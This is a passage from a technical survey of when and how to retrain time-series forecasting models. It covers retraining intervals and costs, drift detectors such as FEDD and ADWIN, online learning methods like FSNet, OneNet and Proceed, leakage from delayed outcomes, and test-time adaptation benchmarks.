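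Probabilistic forecasts lost more accuracy, probably because their margins were based on errors made before the last retraining and so were too narrow or too wide once the size of the errors had changed. Zanotti puts the loss at no more than 5–6%, which fits the daily data. With retraining every month or two, the loss on that data was not significant. On the weekly data, the LSTM and the TCN lost about 12% and the random forest 9%.

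Some of the gains from retraining less often are probably due to chance in training. In Zanotti's tests on the weekly data, NBEATSx and NHITS had errors about 15% lower when fitted once than when refitted every week. A few more weeks of data should not make a network that much worse, and the result without retraining comes from a single fit, which may have been lucky. The LSTM and the TCN both had an RMSSE of 1.960 at all ten retraining intervals. They may have produced nearly the same forecasts whatever the recent sales were, in which case we can learn little about retraining from their accuracy.

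Zanotti also found the best retraining interval for each series in hindsight. For point forecasts, it was typically three to four weeks on the daily data and eight to ten weeks on the weekly data. For probabilistic forecasts, it was about two weeks on the daily data and four weeks on the weekly data. Since the errors were so similar at all intervals, many of these intervals must have come out best by chance, so they are weak grounds for preferring three weeks to six.

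### What the computing costs

Retraining every 30 days instead of every week cut LightGBM's total computing time on the daily data by 70%, but the perceptron's by only 31%. Zanotti's totals include the time spent producing forecasts. This was most of the networks' computing time, and changing the retraining schedule doesn't reduce it.

To estimate the cost of computing time, Zanotti assumed a price of \$3.50 an hour and a retailer the size of Walmart, with 200,000 products in 5,000 stores. Averaged over the models, a year of daily forecasts would cost about \$755,000 with weekly retraining, \$380,000 with retraining every 30 days and \$270,000 with none. For weekly forecasts, the average falls from \$259,000 with weekly retraining to \$70,000 with retraining every four weeks, but the random forest alone accounts for 62% of the \$259,000. In *The cost of ensembling*, Zanotti (2025) notes that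 forecasters who average several models have to retrain all of them, which multiplies the cost.

These sums are small for a retailer of that size, as Zanotti concedes. The largest saving from moving to a 30-day interval, \$1.07 million for LightGBM, is about a tenth of a cent per product and store per year. Retraining that model once costs roughly 0.003 cents per series. If an extra unit of squared error in the sales example costs the shop one cent a week, then $c$ is about 0.003 and $r^*$ is less than one week. So computing costs alone can hardly justify a long interval if a model has no other way of adjusting to drift. The time staff spend checking and approving each new model may matter more.

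Retraining less often also saves energy. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) found that retraining frequency had a large effect on a model's energy consumption over a year, while the energy used for predictions hardly depended on the retraining strategy. It recommends designing applications that need less frequent retraining, if the business allows it.

### Forecasts that keep changing

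A retrained model may revise its forecast for next month even though little has happened. Such revisions disrupt orders and staffing plans. Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, measured these revisions as the average relative change in the forecast for a given date from one forecast origin to the next. The study used the same two data sets and retraining intervals, and added 2,557 daily series from M4, covering finance, industry, demographics and other fields.

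Retraining less often left the revisions about the same size or made them smaller, but the effect was large for only a few models. On the M5 data, CatBoost's instability fell from 0.120 with weekly retraining to 0.039 with retraining every 30 days and 0.023 with none. LightGBM's instability fell from 0.054 to 0.052, while linear regression's rose slightly, from 0.188 to 0.196. On the daily data, the ranges in the probabilistic forecasts were about equally stable however often the models were retrained. Zanotti recommends retraining every 21 to 30 days for daily data and up to every eight weeks for weekly data.

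However, stable forecasts are harmful if they fail to reflect changes in sales. Without retraining, the TCN's instability on M5 fell from 0.497 to 0.003, which means that new sales had almost no effect on its forecasts.

### Why the models stayed accurate without retraining

The stability study also included two local methods, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, a family of models that predict a series from its own past values and errors. Without updates for a year, their errors on the M4 series rose much more than those of the global models. The RMSSE of exponential smoothing rose from 1.606 to 5.449 and that of ARIMA from 1.621 to 5.674, while that of linear regression, fitted as a global model, rose only from 1.578 to 1.584.

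Zanotti attributes the difference to global models being less sensitive to updates because they learn across many series. The stability figures suggest a simpler explanation. Without retraining, the instability of exponential smoothing fell to exactly zero, so its forecast for any given date never changed. The model evidently received no new observations, which left its state fixed along with its parameters. The instability of linear regression stayed at 0.013, so new data must still have been reaching its forecasts.

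The regression and tree models received new data through their inputs. Zanotti gave them recent sales and rolling averages of sales, which a program can recompute without refitting the models. *Incremental forecasting*, a documentation page for the Nixtla library that Zanotti used, describes this kind of update, which adds new observations to a trained model and recalculates its lagged inputs. The comparison between local and global models is therefore mostly between models that stopped receiving new data and models that still received it. Exponential smoothing might have done just as well as the global regression if its level had been kept up to date while its constants stayed fixed.

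The level of the M4 series certainly changed over time. The forecasts were for dates an average of about 17 days after the latest data with weekly updates, and about 196 days without updates. If a series takes an independent random step each day, its squared forecast error grows in proportion to the number of days ahead, so the typical error would rise by a factor of about 3.3 without updates. The error of exponential smoothing rose by a factor of 3.4. Linear regression did only 0.4% worse on the same data, which is good evidence that fixed parameters can cope with a wandering level if the inputs include recent values.

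The M5 data are a much easier test. On these series, exponential smoothing had an error only 5% higher when it received no new data for a year than when it was updated weekly, so there was little change for any model to miss. Zanotti names as a limitation that demand in both retail data sets was stable, without significant trends or concept drift. None of these results shows that retraining is unnecessary when the relation between inputs and sales changes.

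The expanding window also limited how much retraining could help. The daily series had at least two years of data, so a month of new observations was at most about 4% of the training set. If the level of a series jumped and a forecaster refitted a two-year average a month later, 92% of the squared error from the jump would remain. A study that varied both the window and the retraining interval could find larger benefits from frequent retraining.

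### Series with known breaks

Few studies compare retraining intervals on data with a known break. Katz did so with simulated series. Complete refitting at every period was clearly the best policy when the series had an abrupt and lasting shift. For series with outliers or a short burst of unusual values, policies that rarely updated did better, because reacting to the disturbance did more harm than ignoring it.

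On real data, the French load model described earlier became inaccurate during the lockdown even though it received the previous day's load. The European energy crisis lasted longer. In *Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026), a standard regression model with a one-year training window had a mean absolute error of 7.88 before the crisis, 32.54 during it (September 2021 to mid-January 2023), and 17.01 in the following year. Some of the increase occurred because prices were much higher during the crisis. The study does not compare retraining intervals.

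Two other recent studies do compare intervals, with mixed results. *ML-Based Bidding Price Prediction for Pay-As-Bid Ancillary Services Markets* (2025) forecasts prices in the auctions for standby capacity on the German power grid. Weekly and monthly retraining changed revenue only marginally and made some models slightly worse. The study left out daily retraining, which would have needed about 30 times the resources of monthly retraining, on the assumption that the market changes little from day to day. The test period was only a seventh of the data, so retraining could not add much to the training set. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) forecasts the load on computer systems and compares monthly retraining with less frequent retraining triggered by an alarm. Monthly retraining usually had a substantially lower error on one machine, but alarm-triggered retraining did better on several others.

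A forecaster who tests intervals on a calm year will therefore tend to choose one that is too long for a turbulent year. In the sales example, the best interval is ten weeks when $q = 0.01$ and $c = 0.5$. If the drift ratio rises to 0.16, making the typical weekly step four times as large, the best interval falls to two or three weeks. Keeping the ten-week schedule would then give a loss of 0.77 a week, compared with about 0.33 for the best schedule.

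## Retraining only when a change is detected

Forecasters can run a drift detector, a statistical test for change, alongside a model and retrain only when it raises an alarm, rather than on a fixed schedule. This should mean fewer retrainings when little changes and a faster response to a sudden break. How well it works depends on how reliably the detector distinguishes change from noise, and on how much data from after the change is available when it raises an alarm.

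### Errors or features

*ConceptExplorer* (2020) divides detectors into those that monitor a model's performance and those that compare distributions of the data. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and colleagues published in 2004, monitors performance. It was built for classifiers, which predict categories, and tracks their error rate. DDM warns when the error rate is about two standard errors above its lowest level so far and raises an alarm at about three.

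ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent values, usually errors, and compares the older part with the newer part. According to *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026), it reports a change when the averages of the two parts differ by more than a Hoeffding bound, a limit on how much they are likely to differ by chance alone.

Other detectors compare features of the series itself, such as its variance, between an earlier and a recent period, without using the forecasts. They can react sooner, because nobody can score a four-week-ahead forecast until the four weeks have passed. But they also react to changes that don't make the forecasts worse. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), three standard tests found a shift in all eight tasks of one benchmark, but the strength of their signals correlated at most 0.19 with how badly the models' prediction ranges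 failed.

### False alarms and delay

Suppose the fixed model in the weekly sales example has the mean exactly right until the mean jumps up by one noise standard deviation. The simplest detector raises an alarm when a week's sales exceed the forecast by more than two standard deviations. Before the jump, false alarms occur in 2.3% of weeks, or once every 44 weeks. After the jump, sales exceed the threshold in 16% of weeks, so detection takes about six weeks on average. A threshold of three standard deviations makes false alarms very rare but raises the average delay to 44 weeks.

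Averaging several errors gives a better trade-off. The last two rows of the table are for a detector that tests the average error over each four-week block, when the jump occurs at the start of a block.

| Alarm when | Average weeks between false alarms | Average weeks to detect the jump |
|---|---|---|
| One week's error exceeds 2 | 44 | 6 |
| One week's error exceeds 3 | 741 | 44 |
| Four-week average exceeds 1 | 176 | 8 |
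| Four-week average exceeds 1.5 | 2,963 | 25 |

In *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012) instead smooth the errors exponentially and let the user choose the average time between false alarms. The best choice depends on how often changes occur. In simulated data where the two categories swapped places after 50 observations, a linear classifier was right 63% of the time with a detector set to one false alarm per 100 observations, and 59% with one per 600. When the swap came after 200 observations, both settings gave 71%, because the more sensitive detector had more time to discard a good model by mistake.

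Slow drift is much harder to detect. With $q = 0.01$, the mean typically moves by 0.45 standard deviations in 20 weeks. If it then stayed there, the more sensitive four-week rule would need about another 30 weeks to detect the difference. A ten-week schedule, the best fixed interval in the earlier example, would have retrained several times by then. Detectors that monitor errors have a different problem with models that have a state, because these models adapt without retraining. Exponential smoothing with $\alpha = 0.3$ closes three quarters of the gap within four weeks of a jump, so the errors shrink before the detector has collected much evidence.

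*An Adaptive Learning System for Time Series Forecasting* (Cavalcante, 2017) compared change detectors on simulated series with ten known changes each. Detectors that monitored forecast errors raised the fewest false alarms but generally took longer to detect a change. Those that tested the raw values raised the most false alarms but were among the quickest.

### How FEDD works

Feature Extraction Drift Detection (FEDD) is a feature-based detector designed for time series. *Prepared for the Unknown*, the study of computer loads at the bank ING, calls it the most popular detector of its kind.

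FEDD starts from a reference window, a stretch of the series that represents normal behaviour, and summarises it in a vector $v_0$ of eight kinds of feature. Six are linear: variance, autocorrelation, partial autocorrelation, skewness, kurtosis and the turning-point rate (how often the series switches between rising and falling). The other two, mutual information and bicorrelation, capture nonlinear dependence between values at different times. FEDD then computes the same features for a current window, which moves forward with each observation, and measures the cosine distance between the two vectors:

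$$d_t = 1 - \frac{v_0 \cdot v_t}{\lVert v_0 \rVert\,\lVert v_t \rVert}$$

The distance is zero if the vectors point in the same direction. For example, if the only two features are autocorrelation and turning-point rate, and they change from 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.6, the distance is 0.27. A feature with much larger values than the others dominates the result. Cavalcante's extension of FEDD uses a different distance for this reason, and gives more weight to features that normally vary little.

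Individual distances are noisy, so FEDD smooths them exponentially, as Ross and colleagues do with errors. It raises an alarm when the smoothed distance is too many standard deviations above its usual level. Because the old reference window is then out of date, FEDD stays inactive until it has enough observations for a new one.

None of the eight features measures the level of the series directly. If sales jump and then scatter around the new mean as before, the variance rises while the current window contains data from before and after the jump, then falls back. FEDD therefore has only a limited time to detect the kind of break that most harms a model with a fixed mean.

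### Alarms against monthly retraining at ING

ING forecasts the CPU and memory use of its servers two weeks ahead. The study covers 16 hourly series, each with its own LightGBM model, from eight machines over about nine months of 2023. The researchers fitted each model to the first eight weeks, chose its settings on the next two, and used the rest for testing. FEDD compared a reference window of eight weeks with a current window of two. If it raised an alarm during a week, the researchers retrained the model at the end of that week on all the data so far. They considered it impractical to retrain at the moment of an alarm, because a data scientist has to check each new model.

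Retraining only when a change was detected required 50% to 67% fewer retrainings than monthly retraining, which is consistent with two or three per series instead of six or seven. Accuracy, measured by the MASE, was better on seven series, equal on one and worse on eight. Most differences were small, with a median loss of about 0.5%, but on the memory series of Machine 3 the error was 19.2% higher.

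Both series from Machine 3 had short, sudden and frequent changes. On the CPU series, which also did worse with alarms, the researchers found that FEDD raised an alarm and the model was refitted, but the training data contained too little of the new pattern for the model to learn it. The series then changed again over roughly the next six weeks without another alarm, probably because FEDD was still inactive. Under the monthly schedule, retraining continued throughout. The researchers suggest keeping a schedule for series like these and using alarms for the rest.

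The study doesn't compare FEDD with retraining every two months, which would also have halved the number of retrainings. So it shows that these models needed less retraining, but not that FEDD's alarms timed the retraining better than a slower schedule would have.

### What to refit on after an alarm

An alarm signals that old data may mislead, but the forecaster may still have little new data. Refitting the sales model four weeks after the jump leaves only four observations from the new regime. An average of those four has an MSFE of 1.25, compared with 1.64 for an average of the last 17 weeks. Waiting for more data keeps the old model in use, which adds one unit of squared error every week. A good detector makes the shortage worse because it raises the alarm sooner, when there are fewer new observations.

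Monthly retraining can correct a poor first refit because each later retraining includes another month of data from the new regime. If only an alarm triggers retraining, a poor first refit can stay in use until something else changes enough to set off another alarm.

Refitting only on recent data can make forecasts worse if the alarm is false. When the four-week average exceeds 1 purely by chance, a forecaster who refits on those weeks will set the mean about 1.2 too high. This raises the MSFE from 1 to 2.44, a larger increase in error per week than ignoring a real jump would cause.

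Some methods start saving data before the alarm. Ross and colleagues store observations once the moving average crosses a warning level, set at half the alarm level, and refit on them if an alarm follows. This changed accuracy by at most one percentage point in their simulations. *Domain Specific Concept Drift Detectors for Predicting Financial Time Series* (Neri, 2021) also starts the new training set at the warning, but needs at least 30 observations to fit a model. Cavalcante keeps earlier models and reuses one if the new features resemble those it was trained on, which helps only if an old regime returns. Besides the usual options of retraining and doing nothing, *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) includes alerting staff and going back to an earlier model.

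### Taking costs into account

A detector's threshold controls how often it raises false alarms, but that rate has no fixed relation to the cost of retraining. In a paper on retraining as Bayesian inference, Katz proposes retraining when the probability of a shift exceeds the cost of an unnecessary retraining divided by the cost of missing a shift. If missing a shift costs five times as much, a probability above 20% is enough, whereas a conventional significance test would require much stronger evidence.

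In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol and colleagues forecast the model's accuracy instead of using a detector. They define a ratio $\alpha$, the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. Their method, UPF, fits a small regression to the accuracy of earlier models to predict how well the current model and a retrained one would do in later periods. Because these predictions are uncertain, UPF computes one distribution of total costs for retraining now and another for keeping the current model. It retrains if the 95th percentile of cost is lower with retraining. This guards against bad outcomes as well as high average costs.

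The experiments used classification tasks, including predicting whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall. On this task, UPF retrained an average of 0.1 times per run when the retraining cost was high ($\alpha = 0.9$) and 2.5 times when it was low ($\alpha = 0.1$). ADWIN retrained once in both cases, because its alarms don't depend on $\alpha$. At the high and low retraining costs, respectively, total costs were 2.69 and 2.24 for UPF and 3.27 and 2.47 for ADWIN, and would have been 2.68 and 1.93 with perfect knowledge of future accuracy. UPF had the lowest total cost on six of seven data sets, though on some its advantage over CARA, the earlier cost-based method from *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, was negligible.

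*Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026) estimates the loss from waiting to retrain by comparing the model in use with a copy that is updated every period. The best version of the method retrains when the gap between the two is larger than normal for the age of the model in use. In simulated regressions, its total cost was on average 32% lower than that of the best fixed schedule, and it was lower in all 72 settings with a shift. Its advantage over CUSUM, a detector that adds up excess errors until they pass a threshold, was only 2.5%, so most of the gain came from retraining in response to evidence rather than on a schedule. Katz's method also needs an up-to-date copy of the model, so it makes sense mainly when most of the cost of retraining comes from checking and deploying the model.

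### When schedules do better

In Dasari's experiments, periodic retraining was roughly 9 to 16 percentage points more accurate after abrupt and gradual changes than retraining triggered by the ADWIN change detector or a simple error threshold. Triggered retraining did better only when two regimes alternated. The experiments used streams of 10,000 simulated observations with a change halfway through. Each policy could retrain a classifier at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and the model stayed fixed in between.

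The experiment's design partly explains this result. The threshold was an error rate of 27% over 200 predictions, while the normal error rate was 23.8%. With a standard error of 3 points over that many predictions, false alarms were likely to be common, and they used up most of the retraining budget before the change. ADWIN often left retrainings unused, but this did not improve its result because Dasari compared accuracy after the change, not total cost. Katz included the cost of every retraining, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

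Kwak, Jung and Park (2026), in *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*, tested this more directly on eight standard data sets covering electricity, traffic, weather and exchange rates, retraining on the latest 1,000 observations. With DLinear, a simple linear model, periodic retraining reduced the mean squared error by an average of 4.5% relative to no retraining. Retraining only when ADWIN detected a change in the forecast errors reduced it by 3.4%, with half as many retrainings. The gap was largest for exchange rates, where seven scheduled retrainings cut the error by 12% and the single retraining triggered by ADWIN cut it by 5%.

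UPF and CARA did not consistently beat these simpler policies, though the ranking counted forecast errors and used the number of retrainings only to break ties. PILOT, the method that Kwak and colleagues propose, had the best average rank with all three models they tested. It trains a small network to predict from recent errors whether the average error will rise over the next 48 hours, and retrains the forecasting model when the prediction is unusually high. But errors may rise because of noise that retraining cannot remove. PILOT also compares each prediction with its past ones, so it will trigger some retrainings even when nothing has changed. With DLinear, it retrained almost as often as the schedule, and on most data sets its error was less than 1.5% lower.

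## Updating the model after every new observation

A forecaster can avoid deciding when to retrain by adjusting the model slightly after every observation. Like retraining, this online update can change any parameter and doesn't need a rule for how the parameters drift, but it changes them every period, as a time-varying parameter model does. It takes far less computation than a full refit because it uses only the newest data.

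### The learning rate and the speed of forgetting

Most online updates are gradient steps. After each observation, the forecaster calculates the loss $\ell_t$, a measure of the latest forecast error, and its gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small increase in each parameter. Each parameter then moves in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_t(\theta_{t-1})$$

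The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In the weekly sales example, the only parameter is the estimated mean. If the loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(y_t-\theta)^2$, the update becomes

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \eta\,(y_t - \theta_{t-1})$$

This is exponential smoothing with $\alpha = \eta$, so the learning rate is also the rate of forgetting.

| Learning rate | Weeks to close half the gap after a jump | MSFE, constant mean | MSFE, drifting mean (q = 0.01) |
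|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 1.005 | 1.508 |
| 0.03 | 23 | 1.015 | 1.184 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 1.053 | 1.105 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1.176 | 1.196 |

The forecaster has to choose $\eta$, whereas the Kalman filter calculates the step size from $q$.

The learning rate $\eta$ is harder to choose when the model has inputs. If the forecast is $\theta x_t$, each update multiplies the old error in $\theta$ by $1-\eta x_t^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$, an input of 1 removes 10% of the error and an input of 3 removes 90%. An input of 5 multiplies the error by −1.5, so a run of such inputs makes the parameter overshoot its true value by more each time. A learning rate that works well when inputs are small can therefore fail when they grow.

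An input of zero leaves $\theta$ unchanged, so the model keeps what it learned earlier. For example, if a shop's model has a separate parameter for sale days, ordinary days don't change it, and it keeps its value until the next sale. In a neural network, most weights contribute to the forecasts for both kinds of day, and every ordinary day moves them towards values that suit ordinary days. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting. If a single shared weight has a learning rate of 0.1, thirty ordinary days leave only 4% of what it learned before them.

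A second obstacle is that deep networks learn slowly online, according to *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2022). Normal training goes through the data many times and averages the gradient over many examples, whereas online training uses each example once, without averaging out its noise.

### FSNet: fast and slow learning

Pham and colleagues designed FSNet to deal with both problems. It starts from a TCN, a convolutional network for sequences, whose weights change slowly through ordinary gradient steps. Each layer also has a small adapter that turns a running average of the layer's recent gradients into multipliers for the layer's weights and outputs. Gradients that keep pointing the same way suggest a real change rather than noise, and the adapter can respond by rescaling the whole layer at once.

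To handle recurring patterns, each layer of FSNet stores 32 sets of past multipliers. FSNet also keeps a faster and a slower average of the gradients. When these averages point in nearly opposite directions, it retrieves the two stored sets that best match the current set and blends them into it. If the shop's sale pattern returns, the network can reuse its earlier adjustment.

The experiments used five real data sets that later studies also used: hourly and 15-minute readings from electrical transformers (ETTh2 and ETTm1), the electricity consumption of 321 customers (ECL), road traffic, and weather. The researchers trained each model on the first quarter of the data and kept updating it on the rest. The baselines were a TCN with plain gradient updates, four methods that mix stored older examples into each update (experience replay), and Informer, a transformer network.

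For forecasts 24 steps ahead, FSNet's mean squared error was lower than the plain TCN's by 17% on ETTh2, 55% on ETTm1, 47% on ECL and 39% on the weather data. On a simulated series with abrupt, recurring changes, its error was 1.30, compared with 1.39 without the memory and 3.73 without the memory or the gradient-based adapter. The adapter therefore accounted for most of the reduction in error, even though the recurring changes suited the memory.

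### OneNet: two models with changing weights

Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *OneNet*, looked at which data the network should use. One kind of model forecasts each variable from its own past, and another also uses the other variables. The first was more robust on data with hundreds of variables and the second did better with only a few, but neither was best throughout a series. OneNet runs one of each, both built on FSNet, and weights their forecasts according to their past losses:

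$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\,e^{-\eta \ell_i}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-\eta \ell_j}}$$

This rule adapts slowly when a different model becomes more accurate. If one model's loss is one unit lower than another's for 50 periods and then one unit higher, their weights become equal again only after another 50 periods, whatever the value of $\eta$. OneNet therefore adds a short-term correction, which a small network computes from the latest forecasts and outcome. Each forecaster also trains on its own error rather than the combined forecast's error, because a model with a weight near zero would otherwise receive almost no gradient and go out of date.

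On four data sets and three horizons (1, 24 and 48 steps), OneNet's average error was 0.747, compared with 1.594 for FSNet, a reduction of 53%. One data set, ECL, accounts for 94% of the improvement, and the average error on the other three fell by 19%. ECL dominates the average because these studies scale each series by its mean and standard deviation in the training period, and consumption in the ECL data later moved so far from its old level that the errors on ECL are many times larger than those on the other data sets. A simple average of OneNet's two forecasters had an error of 0.918, so about 80% of the gain came from adding a second model and the rest from adapting the weights.

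### Outcomes that arrive too late

Suppose that every hour, a model forecasts the next 24 hours. At hour 100 it forecasts hours 101 to 124, and the full error of that forecast is known only at hour 124. The original tests of FSNet and OneNet used the full error to update the models at hour 101, before it would be known in real use.

| Hour | Next forecast | Original tests first train on | A real forecaster can first train on |
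|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Hours 102–125 | Outcomes for hours 101–124 | Outcomes for hours 78–101 |
| 102 | Hours 103–126 | Outcomes for hours 102–125 | Outcomes for hours 79–102 |
| 124 | Hours 125–148 | Outcomes for hours 124–147 | Outcomes for hours 101–124 |

In the original tests, the model has therefore just trained on 23 of the 24 hours it then forecasts. Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025), in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage*, describe the same flaw by assuming that the model uses only data available at the time, in which case all but the last hour of each forecast has already happened.

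This leak lowers the measured error even if nothing drifts. In the sales example with a constant mean, suppose a forecaster averages sales from weeks 1 to 24 and uses the result to "forecast" weeks 2 to 25. The MSFE is 0.962, below the minimum of 1 for a genuine forecast, because 23 of the 24 outcomes are part of the average. If the forecaster instead averages the last 24 weeks before the forecast period, the MSFE is 1.042.

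### The gains after correction

Zhang and colleagues reported results with delayed outcomes in an appendix. The table shows average errors over the same four data sets and three horizons. The last row, from the same paper, shows errors for PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts each variable from its own past. It was not updated after its initial training.

| Method | Immediate outcomes | Delayed outcomes |
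|---|---|---|
| TCN, plain updates | 2.522 | 4.736 |
| DER++ (experience replay) | 2.033 | 4.444 |
| FSNet | 1.594 | 4.919 |
| OneNet | 0.747 | 1.883 |
| PatchTST, no updates | 1.619 | 1.619 |

With the delay, FSNet was less accurate than the plain TCN it was meant to improve on. OneNet remained the best of the updated models, but its average error was higher than that of a good model that was not updated. ECL again has a large effect on this comparison, and OneNet still had the lower error in eight of the twelve cases. The test was also harsher than necessary, because the models trained only once every 24 or 48 steps, although another complete outcome becomes available at every step.

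Zhao and Shen (2024) removed that difference in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*. They updated FSNet, OneNet and PatchTST at every step, either on the example from one step earlier, as in the original tests, or on the latest example whose outcome was complete. Errors were 107% higher on average when the models were updated only on complete outcomes. For forecasts 24 steps ahead on ETTh2, FSNet's error rose from 0.687 to 3.079. Zhao and Shen attribute the gap to drift during the delay, but some of it must come from the leak, as the example with a constant mean shows. In their delayed tests, FSNet's error was on average only about 3% lower than that of a TCN updated with plain gradient steps, and most of that advantage came from ETTm1.

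Plain delayed updates can make a model worse. Lau and colleagues found that they raised the error of the linear model DLinear from 2.27 to 3.04 when forecasting 24 steps ahead on the ETTh2 dataset. On the traffic data, one step ahead, the error with updates rose to about $10^{15}$. The cause was probably an unstable learning rate, since outcomes arrive without delay at that horizon.

### Learning from part of an outcome

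By hour 110, the first ten hours of a 24-hour forecast made at hour 100 can be checked against actual values, and a model could learn from those without waiting for the rest. *Act Now* (2024), which also pointed out the leak, combines quick updates on such partial outcomes with slower updates on complete ones.

Lau and colleagues built a similar method, DSOF, in which a main model makes the forecast and a small second network corrects it. Both train on random batches of recent examples with complete outcomes, and the small network also learns from each new observation immediately. DSOF fills in the hours that are still unknown with the main model's newest forecast and gives later hours less weight. If the main model has missed a change, the small network therefore trains partly on incorrect forecasts.

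With DLinear as the main model, DSOF reduced the error on ETTh2 to 1.70, but it was 1.69 without the small network. DER++, which replays stored examples and waits for complete outcomes, had an error of 1.99. Much of the improvement over plain updates therefore probably came from averaging over several examples. DSOF usually beat the same model without updates, but on ECL it raised the 24-step error of iTransformer, another transformer network, from 4.12 to 5.16.

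### Proceed: adjusting before the forecast

Zhao and Shen try to bridge the delay instead. Their method, Proceed, takes four steps at each time $t$ for a forecast $H$ steps ahead:

1. It makes a gradient step on the latest complete example, whose inputs end at time $t-H$.
2. One small network summarises that example as a vector $c_{t-H}$, and another summarises the current inputs as $c_t$. The difference $\delta = c_t - c_{t-H}$ is the estimated drift.
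3. A third network turns $\delta$ into multipliers for the rows and columns of each weight matrix in the forecasting model.
4. The adjusted model makes the forecast, and Proceed then discards the adjustment.

The multipliers keep the third network small. If $\delta$ had 100 elements and the forecasting model had a million parameters, a single layer that adjusted each parameter separately would need 100 million weights. (Some hypernetworks do generate all the parameters of another model.)

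Before deployment, Proceed learns the link between drift and adjustment from past data in shuffled order, which creates many artificial changes from one set of conditions to another. Zhao and Shen reason that future conditions may be new even when the change that leads to them resembles an earlier one. For example, demand may reach a record level through the same kind of rise that occurred at lower levels in the past data. But the estimate of $\delta$ relies on the current inputs, so Proceed can't adjust for a change before it affects them.

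The tests covered the same five kinds of data at horizons of 24, 48 and 96 steps, and every method received outcomes after a delay. Compared with leaving the model unchanged, Proceed reduced the average error by 42% for a TCN, 10% for PatchTST and 13% for iTransformer. Its errors were 12.5% lower than FSNet's, 13.6% lower than OneNet's and 6.7% lower than those of SOLID++, which trains on past examples with inputs similar to the current ones.

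Much of this gain comes from ordinary updates. Without the drift adjustment, the error was 4.9% higher for PatchTST and 7.3% higher for iTransformer. The benefit varied widely. On ETTh2, 24 steps ahead, PatchTST's error was 2.88 without updates, 2.09 with ordinary updates and 1.74 with Proceed. On the weather data, 96 steps ahead, the error was 1.31 without updates and 1.26 with either ordinary updates or Proceed.

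*Unmix Drift* (November 2026) develops the idea further. Proceed averages everything into one summary before comparing past and present, whereas *Unmix Drift* compares them component by component and then combines the differences.

### Correcting a frozen model

Test-time adaptation keeps the forecasting model fixed and trains only a small adapter around it on new data. This preserves the older patterns the model has learned and leaves few parameters to estimate. *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) names TAFAS as the pioneer of this approach in forecasting. TAFAS adjusts the model's inputs and outputs, and trains on both partial and complete outcomes. PETSA, from *Accurate Parameter-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2025), does the same with fewer parameters. DynaTTA varies the learning rate with the estimated size of the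 shift, and COSA corrects only the outputs.

In *Training on the Future*, Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026) tested all four methods in October under the rule that no update could use an outcome before it was known. They ran the methods from published code, around a frozen PatchTST that forecast 24 steps ahead.

For comparison, the researchers added two simpler correctors. One follows ELF, a method from *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025), which fits a linear model online and weights its forecasts against the frozen model's according to their past errors. The other uses recursive least squares, a textbook method that refits a regression after each observation. Instead of using a learning rate, it down-weights older observations exponentially by a factor $\lambda$. The researchers ran six versions, with $\lambda$ from 0.99 to 1, and took the median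 of the six forecasts and the frozen model's.

| Method | ETTm1 | ETTh2 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two naïve forecasts | 0.963 | 1.120 | 1.043 | 6.456 | 0.783 |
| Frozen PatchTST | 1.524 | 1.373 | 0.655 | 4.755 | 0.413 |
| TAFAS | 1.403 | 1.386 | 0.656 | 4.807 | 0.412 |
| COSA | 1.024 | 1.734 | 0.648 | 5.525 | 0.412 |
| PETSA | 1.502 | 1.441 | 0.787 | 6.622 | 0.460 |
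| DynaTTA | 0.617 | 1.488 | 0.697 | 5.456 | – |
| ELF-style corrector | 0.562 | 1.065 | 0.610 | – | – |
| Recursive least squares | 0.661 | 1.508 | 0.624 | 4.758 | 0.410 |

(The naïve forecasts repeat either the last observation or the value from one season earlier. A dash means that the method was too slow to run on that data set.)

On ETTm1, all four published methods were more accurate than the frozen model, which was itself less accurate than repeating the previous day's values. On the other four data sets, their largest statistically significant gain was 0.5%, for TAFAS on traffic. On the electricity data, all four were significantly worse than no adaptation. The ELF-style corrector beat them on every data set where it ran, though not always significantly. DynaTTA was slightly better than recursive least squares on ETTm1, but each of its updates took about 2,500 times as long.

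Updating on partial outcomes did not clearly help. When Fentazi and colleagues delayed the outcomes by another 24 steps, COSA's error on ETTm1 fell from 1.024 to 0.901. The extra delay stopped COSA from updating on partial outcomes, and those updates had apparently been making its forecasts worse.

Late feedback also makes it hard to choose between models. With a linear model on the weather data, following whichever version of recursive least squares had the lowest past error gave an error of 10.52, against 1.41 for the frozen model. A failing version stays in use for at least 24 more steps before its errors are known. Taking the median of the versions' forecasts needs no feedback and gave an error of 0.80, but it can't help when most versions are wrong together. On ETTh2, with outcomes 96 steps late, recursive least squares and COSA were both significantly worse than no adaptation. The ELF-style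 corrector did about as well as the frozen model because its weights had shifted back towards that model.

The audit covers only one network and one horizon, so other models may benefit more. *Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting* (September 2026) describes a method that already updates only on known outcomes. The network's initial training mattered more than any adapter. On the same electricity data, a frozen PatchTST had an error of 119.6 with one training procedure and 4.76 with another.

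## Parameters that drift by a statistical rule

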